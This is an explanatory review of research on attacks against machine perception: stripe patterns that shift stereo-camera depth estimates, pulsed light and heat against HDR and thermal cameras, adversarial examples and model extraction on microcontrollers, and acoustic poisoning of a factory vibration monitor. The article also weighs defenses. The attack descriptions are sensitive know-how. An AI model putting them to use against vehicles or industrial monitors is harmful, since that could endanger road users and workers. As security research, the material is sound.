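Carscoops quotes no reply from Flock in August or September. The company could lower the confidence threshold, but the cameras would then take more pictures of things that aren't vehicles. It could also train the model on photographs of wrapped cars or rely more on other cues. Carscoops writes that the cameras already use details such as the wheels and the heat signature. A pattern designed to change how a car looks in visible light may do little to change how warm it is.

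## Striped patterns that make stereo cameras misjudge distance

Cars, drones and robots use stereo cameras to judge how far away obstacles are, partly because the cameras cost less than lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An attack on a stereo camera can shift its distance estimate by a few centimeters or by many meters, whereas an attack on a sign detector either changes the output category or fails. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple repeating patterns can move the apparent position of a real obstacle by up to 20 meters.

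### How two pictures give a distance

A stereo camera photographs the scene through two lenses mounted side by side. The distance between the lenses is the baseline. A nearby object appears in clearly different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place. This shift is called the disparity. Sweetser and Grunnet-Jepsen, in *Optical Filters for Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D4xx*, describe the procedure in Intel's cameras: the software matches points in the left picture to points in the right one, determines the disparity for each pixel and calculates the depth from it. With focal length and disparity both in pixels, the formula is:

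depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 12 centimeters. An obstacle 30 meters away then has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.12 / 30 = 4 pixels. A one-pixel error makes the software place the obstacle at 40 meters if it measures 3 pixels, or at 24 meters if it measures 5. An obstacle 3 meters away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and the same error changes its measured distance by less than 8 centimeters.

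When matching errors are small, each pixel of error changes the measured distance by about distance² / (focal length × baseline). The error therefore grows with the square of the distance and as the baseline gets shorter, which is a disadvantage for small devices. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a baseline of 30 centimeters as common in autonomous driving. With that baseline and the focal length from the example, underestimating the shift between the two images by one pixel adds about 0.3 meters to a distance of 10 meters. Intel's *BKM For Tuning D435 and D415 Cameras Webinar Rev3* gives a baseline of 5 centimeters for the RealSense D435, and with that baseline the same mistake adds 2.5 meters.

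### Why repetition confuses the matching

The software must find the point in the right picture that shows the same spot as a given point in the left one. A classical algorithm compares the surroundings of the point with those of candidates along the same row, calculates a matching cost for each, which is lower the more alike they look, and chooses the candidate with the lowest cost. A door handle usually has one good match, but the pickets of a fence look alike, so the cost is almost as low one or two pickets along. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this in a formula where the cost is nearly the same at the true disparity and at every disparity that differs from it by a whole number of repeats. Choosing the wrong picket can cause an error of many pixels, far more than ordinary matching error.

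When several candidate matches are almost equally good, tiny differences determine which one the software chooses. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the weakness to differences introduced by pixel sampling and calibration. Sampling divides a continuous scene into pixels, and the edge of a picket may fall in the middle of a pixel in one picture and between two pixels in the other. Calibration establishes how the two lenses are positioned relative to each other, so that the software can line up the pictures. On a surface with distinctive details, a slight inaccuracy in either has little effect on which match is chosen.

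A blank wall causes the opposite problem because it has nothing to match. According to *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (2022), stereo cameras usually give no depth for such areas. The rest of the system can recognize a missing value and slow down or use another sensor, but a wrong value from a repeating pattern can look like any other measurement.

Engineers knew about this ambiguity long before 2026. *MonSter* (2019) lists repeated horizontal patterns among the inherent pitfalls of stereo vision. Intel advised "Avoid Repetitive Structures" in its webinar slides and published a white paper on reducing the effect in its D400 cameras. In *Wrong depth value D410*, on a support forum, a customer named Lars described a case with no attacker, in which the camera faced a floor with a repeating pattern. Lars wrote that floors like this normally left areas with no distance, but this one produced a wrong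 distance.

Researchers had also considered deliberate deception. In *How to Evaluate Instrumentation Security of Stereo Vision Cameras*, Yoshida, Nohira and colleagues (2018) examined how to assess resistance to what they called illusion attacks. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that made the software treat two separate light sources as one object, so that it detected an obstacle where there was none. Bhupathiraju and colleagues add the finding that an attacker can finely control the apparent distance of a real obstacle, with simple patterns and on many kinds of system.

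### From the camera to the brakes

The group tested two widely used classical algorithms, block matching (BM) and semi-global block matching (SGBM). BM compares small blocks of pixels, and SGBM also discourages abrupt jumps in disparity between neighboring points. The group also tested three neural networks for stereo depth (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The hardware was two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435.

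The ZED2 produced the errors of up to 20 meters farther and 12 meters closer. These are maximums, so they don't indicate the typical error. They also can't apply at short range, since an obstacle must be more than 12 meters away to appear 12 meters closer. The larger error in the farther direction fits the formula. In the 30-meter example, one pixel too few added 10 meters, while one pixel too many removed only 6.

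Because a wrong distance in a camera's output doesn't by itself show that a vehicle would react, the researchers also ran a real-world evaluation in a driving setting. An attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the announcement from the University of Florida, which led the work, describes a driving scenario in which the team projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made the perception system place part of the vehicle closer than it was. The team used a real vehicle and sensors at the university's controlled test facility, as well as simulation.

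At 20 frames a second, the half-second distance error spans ten frames, so a rule that waits for five frames in a row to agree would not have filtered it out.

The evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The weakness depends on fine details of sampling and calibration that a simulator can only imitate, so this result is weaker evidence about real cars than the braking test. The braking test itself took place under controlled conditions, not in traffic.

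An obstacle that seems too close can cause unnecessary braking, which endangers the vehicles behind. One that seems too far away could be worse. At 40 km/h, a car braking firmly at 6 meters per second squared needs about 10 meters to stop once the brakes engage, so an error of 20 meters is twice the braking distance. However, errors this large are most likely at long range, where the car still has time to take new measurements as it approaches.

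### A weakness that retraining alone would not remove

Wang and colleagues tested printed patterns, computed using surrogate models, on four production cars, and most of the patterns failed. The stereo attack needs no such computation, and its success depends less on transfer between models because all stereo systems compare a left image with a right one. The University of Florida reports that its team found the same underlying vulnerability across the sensors, algorithms and AI models it tested.

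The two classical algorithms contain no trained network, so their maker can't harden them by training on adversarial examples. The networks learn from data, but they work with the same ambiguous pictures. If a striped surface produced identical pairs of pictures at two different distances, no network could tell from those pictures alone which distance was correct. Real scenes usually contain more information, such as the edge of the striped area, the road or the wheels of the car ahead. People use these clues without effort. *DoubleStar* attributes the errors to the lack of such "higher-order perceptions" in depth algorithms, which match similar-looking features as long as their positions are reasonably plausible.

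A better network could therefore solve part of the problem, and some evidence suggests that networks already resist the simplest patterns. *DepthVanish* reports a test in which a model estimated that a patch with a plainly repeated pattern was 7.1 meters away, when the true distance was 7 meters. It concludes that repetition within a patch is not enough and that an effective patch needs optimization. This seems to conflict with the University of Florida's statement that a small, strategically placed pattern can be enough. The findings may differ because of the models, the patterns or the distances. The 2026 study also uses "simple" to mean that the pattern was made without machine learning, which doesn't imply that every repeating pattern will work.

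*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* describes an attack that searches for general pattern features instead of adjusting individual pixels, and repetition was among the most important features it found. In the physical test, a ground vehicle drove toward the patches and stopped 2 meters away. The vehicle had no lidar or other depth sensor, so the researchers had to estimate even the true distances from the pictures. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) relies fully on optimization to compute a surface texture that makes an object blend into the background in the depth estimate. These studies show that learned stereo models are vulnerable, but not how often an unoptimized pattern is enough to fool one. The ZED2 figures don't answer this for networks in general either.

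### Using the ambiguity as a warning

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found state-of-the-art defenses ineffective against their attack. A defense that detects the unusual textures of optimized patches would probably miss ordinary stripes, which also occur on fences, shutters and crosswalks.

The researchers' own defense uses similarity scores, which measure how well the candidate matches fit. On a repeating pattern, several candidates score almost equally well instead of one standing out as it would on a distinctive surface, which can warn the software that the best match may be wrong. For classical algorithms, they developed a software change that detects this and keeps the algorithm from selecting an incorrect depth. They modified the neural models to respond differently when a repeating pattern appears. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, contrasts this with "just adding more data" to train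 a model on more examples of problematic patterns.

The university's announcement doesn't say how many false distances the defense removes, how often it discards correct ones or how much computing time it takes. The rate of discarded correct distances matters most for safety, because repeating patterns are common on real obstacles and a system that discards every ambiguous match could fail to detect a fence. Intel's tuning guide, *BKMs Tuning RealSense D4xx Cam*, warns more generally that a robot may not detect a real obstacle in front of it if the camera's settings are too conservative. A defense that finds the correct match among the candidates would be better than one that only discards ambiguous matches, but it needs additional information. The wrong reading from the patterned floor suggests that the checks in commercial cameras catch many ambiguous matches but miss some.

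### Pulsed light and heat

Two other studies from 2026 found weaknesses in camera processing that likewise arise before a classifier receives the picture. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) examined high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which merge several exposures of different lengths to keep both bright and dark areas visible. Merging relies on the light staying roughly constant across the exposures. Pulsed light reaches some exposures more than others, and can make the merged picture darker than it would be with no added light.

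The researchers tested eight camera platforms, and the effect ranged from darkening to overexposure. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark relative to a control with continuous light, as did 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera's built-in response to low visibility came on in all ten trials with the attack, and in none of the ten with continuous light or with randomized flashing, so brightness or flicker alone doesn't explain the result. The driving test was more limited. It used a stationary comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the software OpenPilot, and the area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23% of frames. The display also stopped showing the planned path, but the researchers did not determine which part of the software was responsible.

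Thermal cameras, which register heat and help vehicles detect people at night, have different weaknesses. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three such cameras. A thermal camera measures thousands of temperature levels and usually compresses them into 256 shades. A strong heat source can take up so much of that range that a pedestrian fades into the background. This reduced mean average precision, a standard score for detection quality, by up to 50% for pedestrians. The cameras also recalibrate every few minutes, and a heat source present during recalibration can leave a false shape in the image for minutes after the source is gone. In real driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks made the system miss pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and created false obstacles with a 91% success rate.

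In the stereo attack, each of the two pictures can be accurate, and the error arises only when the software compares them. Heat and pulsed light falsify the picture itself, so even a more robust classifier would receive an image in which the pedestrian or the cone may hardly be visible. Adding a second type of camera helps only if the system combines the two sensibly. The thermal attack also reduced precision by 45% in models that combine thermal and ordinary pictures. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, points out that vehicles often give thermal detections more weight when darkness or fog makes the ordinary picture unusable, which is when they have the least other evidence against a false thermal obstacle.

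Both groups placed their defenses in the image processing. Domeke and colleagues reject an exposure that doesn't fit the others before merging. Their method caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, rejected no clean ones, and reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. They measured this on night scenes in their own processing software because camera makers keep theirs closed. The thermal defense reduced the loss of precision from 50% to 4%, but it is uncertain whether manufacturers will adopt it. According to heise online's *Study*, a news article, the researchers alerted some manufacturers of thermal cameras, but Rampazzi does not expect to hear back because the companies rarely disclose anything about their algorithms.

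## Adversarial examples on microcontrollers and other small devices

The classifier on a small device is usually a compressed model, and the maker has often installed the same one in every unit. Compression might make the model harder to fool, but identical copies might let an attacker who opens one unit fool all the others. There is little research on either point. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues counted around 347 publications from 2015 to 2023 on the models, hardware and software of TinyML (machine learning on microcontrollers and similar hardware), but only 9 on its security.

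### From the computer to the board

In an early test, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues at a Bosch subsidiary prepared adversarial examples on a computer and tried them on two small devices (*Enhancing TinyML Security*, 2024). A Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer with 1 gigabyte of memory, ran a model that recognizes handwritten digits. An ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 kilobytes of memory, ran a model that sorts movement readings into three hand gestures. On unaltered inputs, the digit model was right 99.3% of the time and the gesture model 92.37%.

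The researchers perturbed the inputs with a single step along the signs of the gradient, the method of Goodfellow and colleagues. On the Raspberry Pi, the share of inputs misclassified rose from 2.5% at the weakest setting to 67.9% at a strength of 0.31, then leveled off. On the ESP32, it rose from 12.17% to 95.76%. If these shares cover all test inputs, accuracy fell from 99.3% to about 32% for digits and from 92.37% to about 4% for gestures. In that case, more than half of the 12.17% are errors that the gesture model also makes without perturbation.

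Shah and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, which is doubtful for the stronger ones. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual for these digit images, a strength of 0.31 changes each pixel by almost a third of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues changed pixels by a quarter of the range, and the changes were visible.

Shah and colleagues made the adversarial examples on the same model that they then installed on the device. The test therefore shows that the examples still work after the model is converted to the device's file format, not that they transfer between different models. At the strengths reported for both the devices and the computer, the error rates match exactly. The group concludes that hardware and model size hardly affect the risk. The matching error rates support the claim about hardware, but a comparison of two models built for different tasks can't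 establish the claim about size. The paper also gives no bit width for the converted models, so it provides little evidence about quantization.

In the same study, the researchers tried query-based extraction by feeding artificial inputs to each model and training a second model on the answers. The copy of the digit model reached 90% accuracy and the copy of the gesture model 69.23%. They did not report fidelity, but the accuracies limit how high it can be. The gesture copy is right on 69.23% of inputs and the original on 92.37%, so the two must disagree on at least 23.14% of inputs, and fidelity is at most 76.9%. For the digits, the limit is 90.7%. The researchers did not make adversarial examples on the copies, so they did not establish whether copies of this quality are good enough for an attack.

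### How rounding changes a perturbation

Suppose quantization rounds the output of one unit in a network to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If a perturbation raises the output from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so the perturbation disappears. But if the same perturbation raises the output from 0.54 to 0.56, the rounded value goes from 0.5 to 0.6, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1. Rounding removes or amplifies changes in this way at thousands of units in every layer, so the overall effect depends on the model and on the size of the perturbation.

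Rounding also interferes with the search for adversarial examples. An attacker who can't compute the gradient can estimate it by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in input. In the example, the true ratio is 1. After rounding, the attacker measures 0 in the first case and 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 in the second. A search guided by such estimates stalls or overshoots, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

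This effect, called gradient masking, makes adversarial examples harder to find but no rarer. An attacker can get around it by searching for examples on a similar model without rounding and then trying them on the quantized one. A fair test of a quantized model therefore has to include examples made on other models.

### Comparing 32, 16 and 8 bits

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks on three image classifiers small enough for microcontrollers, each in a 32-bit version and in quantized 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They ran the experiments on two identical STM32 boards. One model sorts small pictures into ten categories, one detects whether a person is present, and one recognizes coffee plant diseases. Quantization reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

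The table gives the accuracy of the ten-category model, so a higher number means that the attack did less damage.

| Attack | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, run on each version | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, examples from the 32-bit version | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, examples from the 32-bit version | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
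| AutoAttack, examples from the 32-bit version | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. It barely lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy when run directly on that model, but the examples it found on the 32-bit version cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 29.9%. The direct search had therefore missed most of the adversarial examples for the 8-bit model. Another attack, which estimates gradients, had no effect when run directly on the 8-bit model, but its examples from the 32-bit version reduced the accuracy to 39.6%. Costa and Pinto also estimated the gradients and found that 70% of the values were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

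DeepFool looks for the smallest change that produces an error, so its examples lie just across the line between two categories. Rounding shifts that line slightly, which puts many of them back on the correct side, and the 8-bit model still classified 78.4% correctly. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, made perturbations about twice as large by the study's measure of total distortion, and rounding gave almost no protection against them.

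Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization moves inputs farther from the decision boundary and that 8-bit models are therefore generally more robust. Part of their evidence is that one attack needed a distortion of 1.38 on the 8-bit model and 0.19 on the 32-bit one. But an attack's distortion is only an upper limit on the true distance, because a poor search can miss closer examples. AutoAttack's examples had an average distortion of 0.17 and fooled the 8-bit model on about nine pictures in ten. Masking therefore better explains much of the apparent extra distance. The coffee model shows the same pattern, with distortions of 25.56 for the direct attack and 2.87 for AutoAttack.

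The pair also attribute poor transfer to quantization changing the gradient's direction. They compared the gradients of the 32-bit and quantized models on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.99 for the coffee model but 0 for the other two, even at 16 bits. The zeros are hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's success, since that attack relies largely on gradients from the 32-bit model.

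A later study, *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), found almost no change of direction, with a similarity of at least 0.996. It tested two networks that infer from brain waves which of four movements a person is imagining. It simulated 8-bit rounding in a way that leaves a usable gradient, so the attack could work on the quantized model directly. The attack reduced one network's accuracy from 57.39% to 22.83% at 32 bits, and from 57.42% to 22.57% at 8 bits. Adversarial examples made for either version were at least 97.9% as effective on the other version as examples made for that version.

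Removing half of the weights, another way to shrink a model, didn't protect this network against direct attack either, although transfer became slightly weaker. With 70% of the weights removed, the network was already guessing among four answers, so the small drop in accuracy under attack, from 25.96% to 24.01%, isn't evidence of robustness. Rehman and Shafique checked the 8-bit simulation on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer far more powerful than a microcontroller, and 95% to 98% of the predictions agreed. The Jetson still ran parts of the model at 32 bits.

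### Going around the hidden gradient

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an extracted copy is good enough to attack a quantized model. It assumed an attacker who has a device for a limited time, can feed in images behind the sensor and sees only the label the model returns, without knowing the architecture or weights. The researchers sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit model and trained a full-precision copy on the labels. Sending that many images would take at least 28 minutes at 30 images a second, the rate the camera on their test boards can deliver.

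The copies reached a fidelity of 82% to 84%. Adversarial examples made on the copy lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit ten-category model from 85.30% to 38.00%, a loss of 47.30 points. The best attack made directly on the quantized model, with access to its confidence scores, lowered accuracy by only 19.70 points. A copy that disagrees with the model on about one input in six was therefore good enough, at least when the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong answer. Making the copy also takes 50,000 queries only once, whereas attacks that work from labels alone need thousands for every adversarial example.

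Against full-precision models, attacking through a copy worked less well than existing attacks. This fits the masking explanation, since a copy is most useful when the original's gradient is hidden. However, the test favored the attacker by taking the 50,000 pictures from the target's training data. Someone attacking a doorbell camera would have to collect similar pictures, and the copy's fidelity could be lower.

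These studies give device makers little reason to rely on quantization as a defense. It blocks some very small perturbations and hinders some searches run directly on the quantized model, but it does little against an attacker who crafts somewhat larger perturbations on a full-precision model. Attackers can also exploit quantization by planting backdoors that become active only after a model is quantized.

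### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment of the model's weights. The training program looks for the perturbation that increases the error most, within a fixed limit ε on the change to each input value, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed example. As a formula, the program chooses the weights that minimize

average over the training examples of [ the largest error for any perturbation of size at most ε ]

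The worst perturbation changes with the model, so the search for it has to start again after each adjustment. If each search takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long.

In the earlier example of a linear score, a photograph scored +0.4 and the worst perturbation lowered the score by 1.0. Adversarial training would adjust the weights to keep the score above zero even after the worst perturbation. This may require dropping weak clues that help with ordinary pictures but that a small perturbation can reverse, which is one reason clean accuracy usually falls.

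Costa and Pinto trained their 32-bit models this way and then quantized them. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the 8-bit ten-category model rose from 9.8% to 73.2%, and that of the coffee model from 9.5% to 76.9%. The attacks ran on the newly trained 32-bit models, so the attacker knew the defense fully and lacked only the quantized versions. On unaltered pictures, the accuracy of the 8-bit models fell by 1 point for coffee plants, 5.7 for the ten categories and 12.5 for detecting people. A 12.5-point loss may be unacceptable in a product that rarely faces an attacker.

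Despite this protection, another attack with no fixed limit on perturbation size still reduced the ten-category model's accuracy to 18.0%, although it needed about two and a half times as much distortion as before. Training against small changes to every pixel also gives no particular protection against a large sticker that changes only a few of them.

### When one device exposes the others

An attacker who extracts the model from one unit can test adversarial examples in private and use the successful ones against the other units. They don't need to guess which model is inside, as Wang and colleagues did with the production cars, or build a copy from queries.

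*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-node attack, where a node is any device that runs the same application. The attacker unpacks the application on one device, obtains the model's architecture, weights and defenses, and uses them to make adversarial examples that can also fool the other devices. The attacker does not need to unpack the application on those devices. The paper's defense, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the model, so that an example made on one version is less likely to work on another.

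VeilNN changes both the structure and the weights of the model. It adds units and layers whose effects cancel out, and splits or merges existing layers. These structural changes make the model harder to analyze and are meant to keep an attacker from recovering the original from a modified version. VeilNN also alters the weights slightly, which moves the boundaries between categories. Only the weight changes can reduce the transfer of adversarial examples, because a model with a split layer still gives the same answer as the original to every input.

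The researchers measure the danger by making adversarial examples on each version, testing them on all the others and averaging the success rates. They call this average the cross-node attack success rate. The defense rate is 100% minus this average.

At the recommended strength of modification, VeilNN's defense rate averaged 49.19% across five attacks, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also describe the 49.19% as a reduction in the success rate, but the two descriptions agree only if every attack would have succeeded without VeilNN. That is the case when the devices run identical models and one counts only examples that have already fooled the first device.

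VeilNN's defense rate fell from 56.92% to 35.29% as the perturbations grew. Training a separate model for each device gave lower rates, from 44.29% to 29.83%, and required full retraining, which VeilNN avoids. The modified models' accuracy on ordinary images differed from the original's by an average of 3.29%. The added units and layers also need memory and computing time, which are scarcer on a microcontroller than on a phone, and the maker has to generate, test and update many versions instead of one. The experiments used networks such as AlexNet and a vision transformer, which are far too large for the boards in the microcontroller studies.

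An attacker who had the original model achieved a success rate of 80.03% against the modified versions, compared with 45.51% for one who had only a single modified version, so the maker must keep the original secret. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct it by comparing models from several devices. The structural changes are meant to prevent this.

In the same comparison, adversarial training had a defense rate of 0%. This result follows from the test's design, because if all devices carry the same adversarially trained model, every example that fools one of them fools them all. The metric doesn't measure how many such examples the attacker can find, which is what adversarial training reduces. The two defenses could therefore complement each other. As a hypothetical example, if adversarial training limits an attacker to 30% of inputs on their own device, and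 half of those examples also fool a modified version, the attack succeeds on 15% of inputs on the modified version. In practice, examples that fool a hardened model may transfer at a different rate.

### Detecting an attack in the power supply

AdvScan monitors the chip's power use and leaves the model unchanged. Paul and Zuzak (2026) designed it for device owners who license a model from another company and can't inspect or retrain it. An adversarial picture of a 0 that the model reads as a 6 activates the network's units a little differently from a real 6, so the chip processes different numbers and its power use changes slightly.

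Before deployment, the owner records the device's power use for about a hundred ordinary inputs in each category. One recording serves as the category's reference, and how closely the others match it shows how much normal recordings vary. In operation, AdvScan compares each new recording with the reference for the category the model predicted. It raises an alarm if, according to a statistical test, a normal recording would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of deviating that much. The test uses only the power recorded during the network's last layer, where the differences were clearest.

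In 318,400 tests with ordinary and adversarial inputs on two STM32 microcontrollers, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. The models classified digits, small pictures and spoken commands. Running AdvScan on the microcontroller itself increased the time per input from about 1 millisecond to 2.6 milliseconds. If a second chip does the analysis, the model can answer without delay, but the alarm may come after the device has acted.

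The absence of false alarms doesn't show that there would be none in continuous use. A camera that classifies ten pictures a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, so at the false-alarm rate that the threshold implies, 1 in 100,000, it would raise about nine false alarms daily. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the calculation assumes that the similarities follow a normal distribution, and a hundred recordings are too few to confirm this for such rare deviations. Paul and Zuzak also give no separate results for ordinary inputs that the model misclassifies, which might produce unusual power use too. The owner has to repeat the calibration after every model update, and from time to time because temperature and aging affect the measurements.

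Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows about the detector and its threshold. This attacker started with a strong perturbation and weakened it until the alarm stopped. In all 500 runs for each type of attack, the perturbation was too weak to fool the model by the time the alarm stopped. But the attacker adjusted only the strength of the perturbation and never tried to make the power use look normal. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the detector would work against an attacker who designs examples to evade it.

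On this point, the evidence for adversarial training is stronger, because Costa and Pinto attacked the hardened 32-bit models directly. AdvScan doesn't lower the model's accuracy or need the model maker's cooperation, but it needs a way to measure each device's power use and a safe response to an alarm. A voice-controlled lamp can simply ignore a suspicious command, but if a car's camera withholds a suspicious detection of a pedestrian, the attacker may have succeeded in hiding the pedestrian.

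## A factory vibration monitor trained on false readings

If someone falsifies a device's sensor while the device is learning, the error can stay in the model after the interference stops. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, using a monitor that detects faults in factory machines from their vibration. They used sound to falsify the vibration sensor while the monitor was learning what normal operation looks like, and the monitor later classified a faulty fan as normal. The false data arrived through the sensor, whereas attackers who poison image collections alter stored files.

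### Recognizing faults without examples of them

The sensor is an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration. Software turns each series of measurements into a spectrum, which lists the vibration's strength at each frequency. An unbalanced blade or a worn bearing changes the spectrum.

Factories have many recordings of machines running normally and few of any particular fault, so the monitor learns only from normal operation. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The version Ino and colleagues tested takes in 800 numbers, compresses them to 10 in the middle layer, and outputs 800. The network can reproduce an input well only if the input follows the patterns it has learned.

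As a much smaller example, suppose a machine produces two numbers, and in normal operation the second is always twice the first. The network can then represent both with one number and rebuild the reading (3, 6) exactly. If a fault produces (3, 9), which breaks the pattern, the closest reading the network can rebuild is (4.2, 8.4), which is off by 1.2 and 0.6. The monitor combines these differences into one reconstruction error and reports a fault if the error exceeds a threshold.

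### Why the monitor learns on site

A machine's vibration depends on its surroundings, so a model trained in a laboratory may not work well in a factory. Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2022), in *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*, trained models on a cooling fan in a quiet office and tested them next to a ventilation fan. These models failed to recognize the cooling fan's normal operation at 2,500 revolutions per minute, while a model trained next to the ventilation fan accurately distinguished it from other speeds. Learning on site also saves battery power, because the device transmits a 20-byte result instead of 2,048 bytes of raw measurements.

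The device in that study has 264 kilobytes of memory, too little for ordinary training. Its networks therefore adjust only the weights between the middle layer and the output, and they update these after every reading, which the device can then discard. This makes learning possible in so little memory, but nobody can later check which readings a model learned from.

Such a simple network can't represent many different patterns, and a fan with three speeds has three normal ones. Sunaga and colleagues solved this by training several small networks, each specializing in one pattern. The monitor runs every new reading through all of them and uses the smallest reconstruction error.

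### How it detects a new normal state

The monitor also has to notice when a new pattern appears. A lasting change in the data is known as concept drift. Yamada and Matsutani (2022), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, detect it by comparing the average of the training readings with a running average of recent ones. After N readings, the device updates the running average as follows:

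new average = (old average × N + new reading) / (N + 1)

Suppose 100 readings have averaged 0 and the machine then switches to a state that gives readings of 5. If the limit for drift is 2, the device reports drift after 67 readings in the new state, when the average is 5 × 67 / 167, or just over 2. It only has to store the averages and a count. The method needed 89% to 96% less memory than the established methods it was compared with, but its accuracy was about 4% lower.

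Ino and colleagues combined this drift detector with the multiple networks. The owner starts a training phase and runs the machine through its normal modes. When the monitor detects drift during this phase, it treats the new readings as another normal state and trains a model for them. The owner doesn't have to supervise the training.

The drift detector registers that the readings have changed, but not why. One of Yamada and Matsutani's tests creates drift by replacing an intact fan with one that has holes in a blade. Even without an attacker, a monitor that learns in response to drift could therefore accept a real fault as normal if the fault developed during the training phase.

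### How an extra model silences the alarm

In a made-up example, the error threshold is 0.3 and a fault produces an error of 0.9 on a model trained on genuine readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor also has a model trained on false readings that resemble this fault, the same fault might produce an error of only 0.1 on that model. The smallest error is then below the threshold, so the monitor reports normal operation.

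With k models and errors e₁ to eₖ, the rule is:

alarm if the smallest of e₁, e₂, …, eₖ exceeds the threshold

Adding a model can lower the smallest error but never raise it, so a new model can only remove alarms. This is intended when the machine has a second speed, which would set off a false alarm if the monitor had only the first model. But an attacker who can choose what the new model learns can also use it to remove alarms.

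The original model remains unchanged, so the monitor still recognizes normal operation and the owner sees no extra false alarms. Poisoning a monitor doesn't require the extra model, however. In an earlier demonstration, the same group poisoned a simpler monitor that had only one model.

### The cooling-fan experiment

Ino and colleagues used two fans of the same type, one with a weight attached to a blade. In the normal condition only the unweighted fan ran, and in the abnormal condition only the weighted one. The imbalance added a peak to the vibration spectrum. In the falsified condition the unweighted fan ran while sound produced a similar peak in the accelerometer's readings.

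The researchers scaled the drift value to stay around 1.0 when nothing changes, and set the limit at 2.0. After the sound began, the value gradually rose past the limit. The monitor then trained a second model on the false readings. The researchers switched off the sound before testing the monitor on both fans.

The error threshold was 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in both runs. Its size has no meaning outside this experiment. The important result is whether the errors fell above or below it.

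| Training | Fan in the test | Model with the smallest error | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Normal | Honest | Below threshold | Normal |
| Honest | Weighted | Honest | Above threshold | Fault |
| Poisoned | Normal | Honest | Below threshold | Normal |
| Poisoned | Weighted | Poisoned | Below threshold | Normal |

The comparison isolates the cause well because the fans and the threshold were the same and only the training differed. The paper presents one run of each kind, so it gives no success rate. The researchers chose the error threshold by hand, for convenience. A stricter threshold might have exposed the weighted fan if the false readings had resembled the real fault less closely.

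### What the attacker needed

The attacker had to be near the sensor, or have a sound source there, during the training phase. This monitor stops learning when that phase ends, so an attacker who arrived later could not affect its training. A monitor that kept adding models during operation would give the attacker more opportunities.

They also had to know what the fault would look like to the sensor. The poisoned model ignores vibrations similar to those it learned, but an unrelated fault should still raise an alarm. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who plans to cause a particular fault or knows that one is developing.

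In the laboratory, the researchers could easily learn how the sensor would register the fault, because they recorded the real fault before imitating it. They used the same sensor on both fans because accelerometers of the same model often differ. An attacker in a factory would usually have to predict how a particular sensor will register a fault that hasn't happened yet.

Results from a small fan are also weak evidence about a large machine, where changing loads and vibration from nearby machines could hide the false peak or make it a poor match for the later fault. The learning ran on a PC, although Sunaga and colleagues had already run four such models on a small device. Ino and colleagues expect the threat to extend to all systems that use sensors, but they tested only one type of accelerometer and one fault. Their claim that the attack works with any number of normal states is better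 supported, because it follows from the smallest-error rule.

### Checking each new normal state

Ino and colleagues tested no defense. The design by Sunaga and colleagues includes one possible safeguard, a button that staff press to mark the current vibration as the new normal. If the device required staff to approve every new model this way, an attacker could no longer add one unnoticed.

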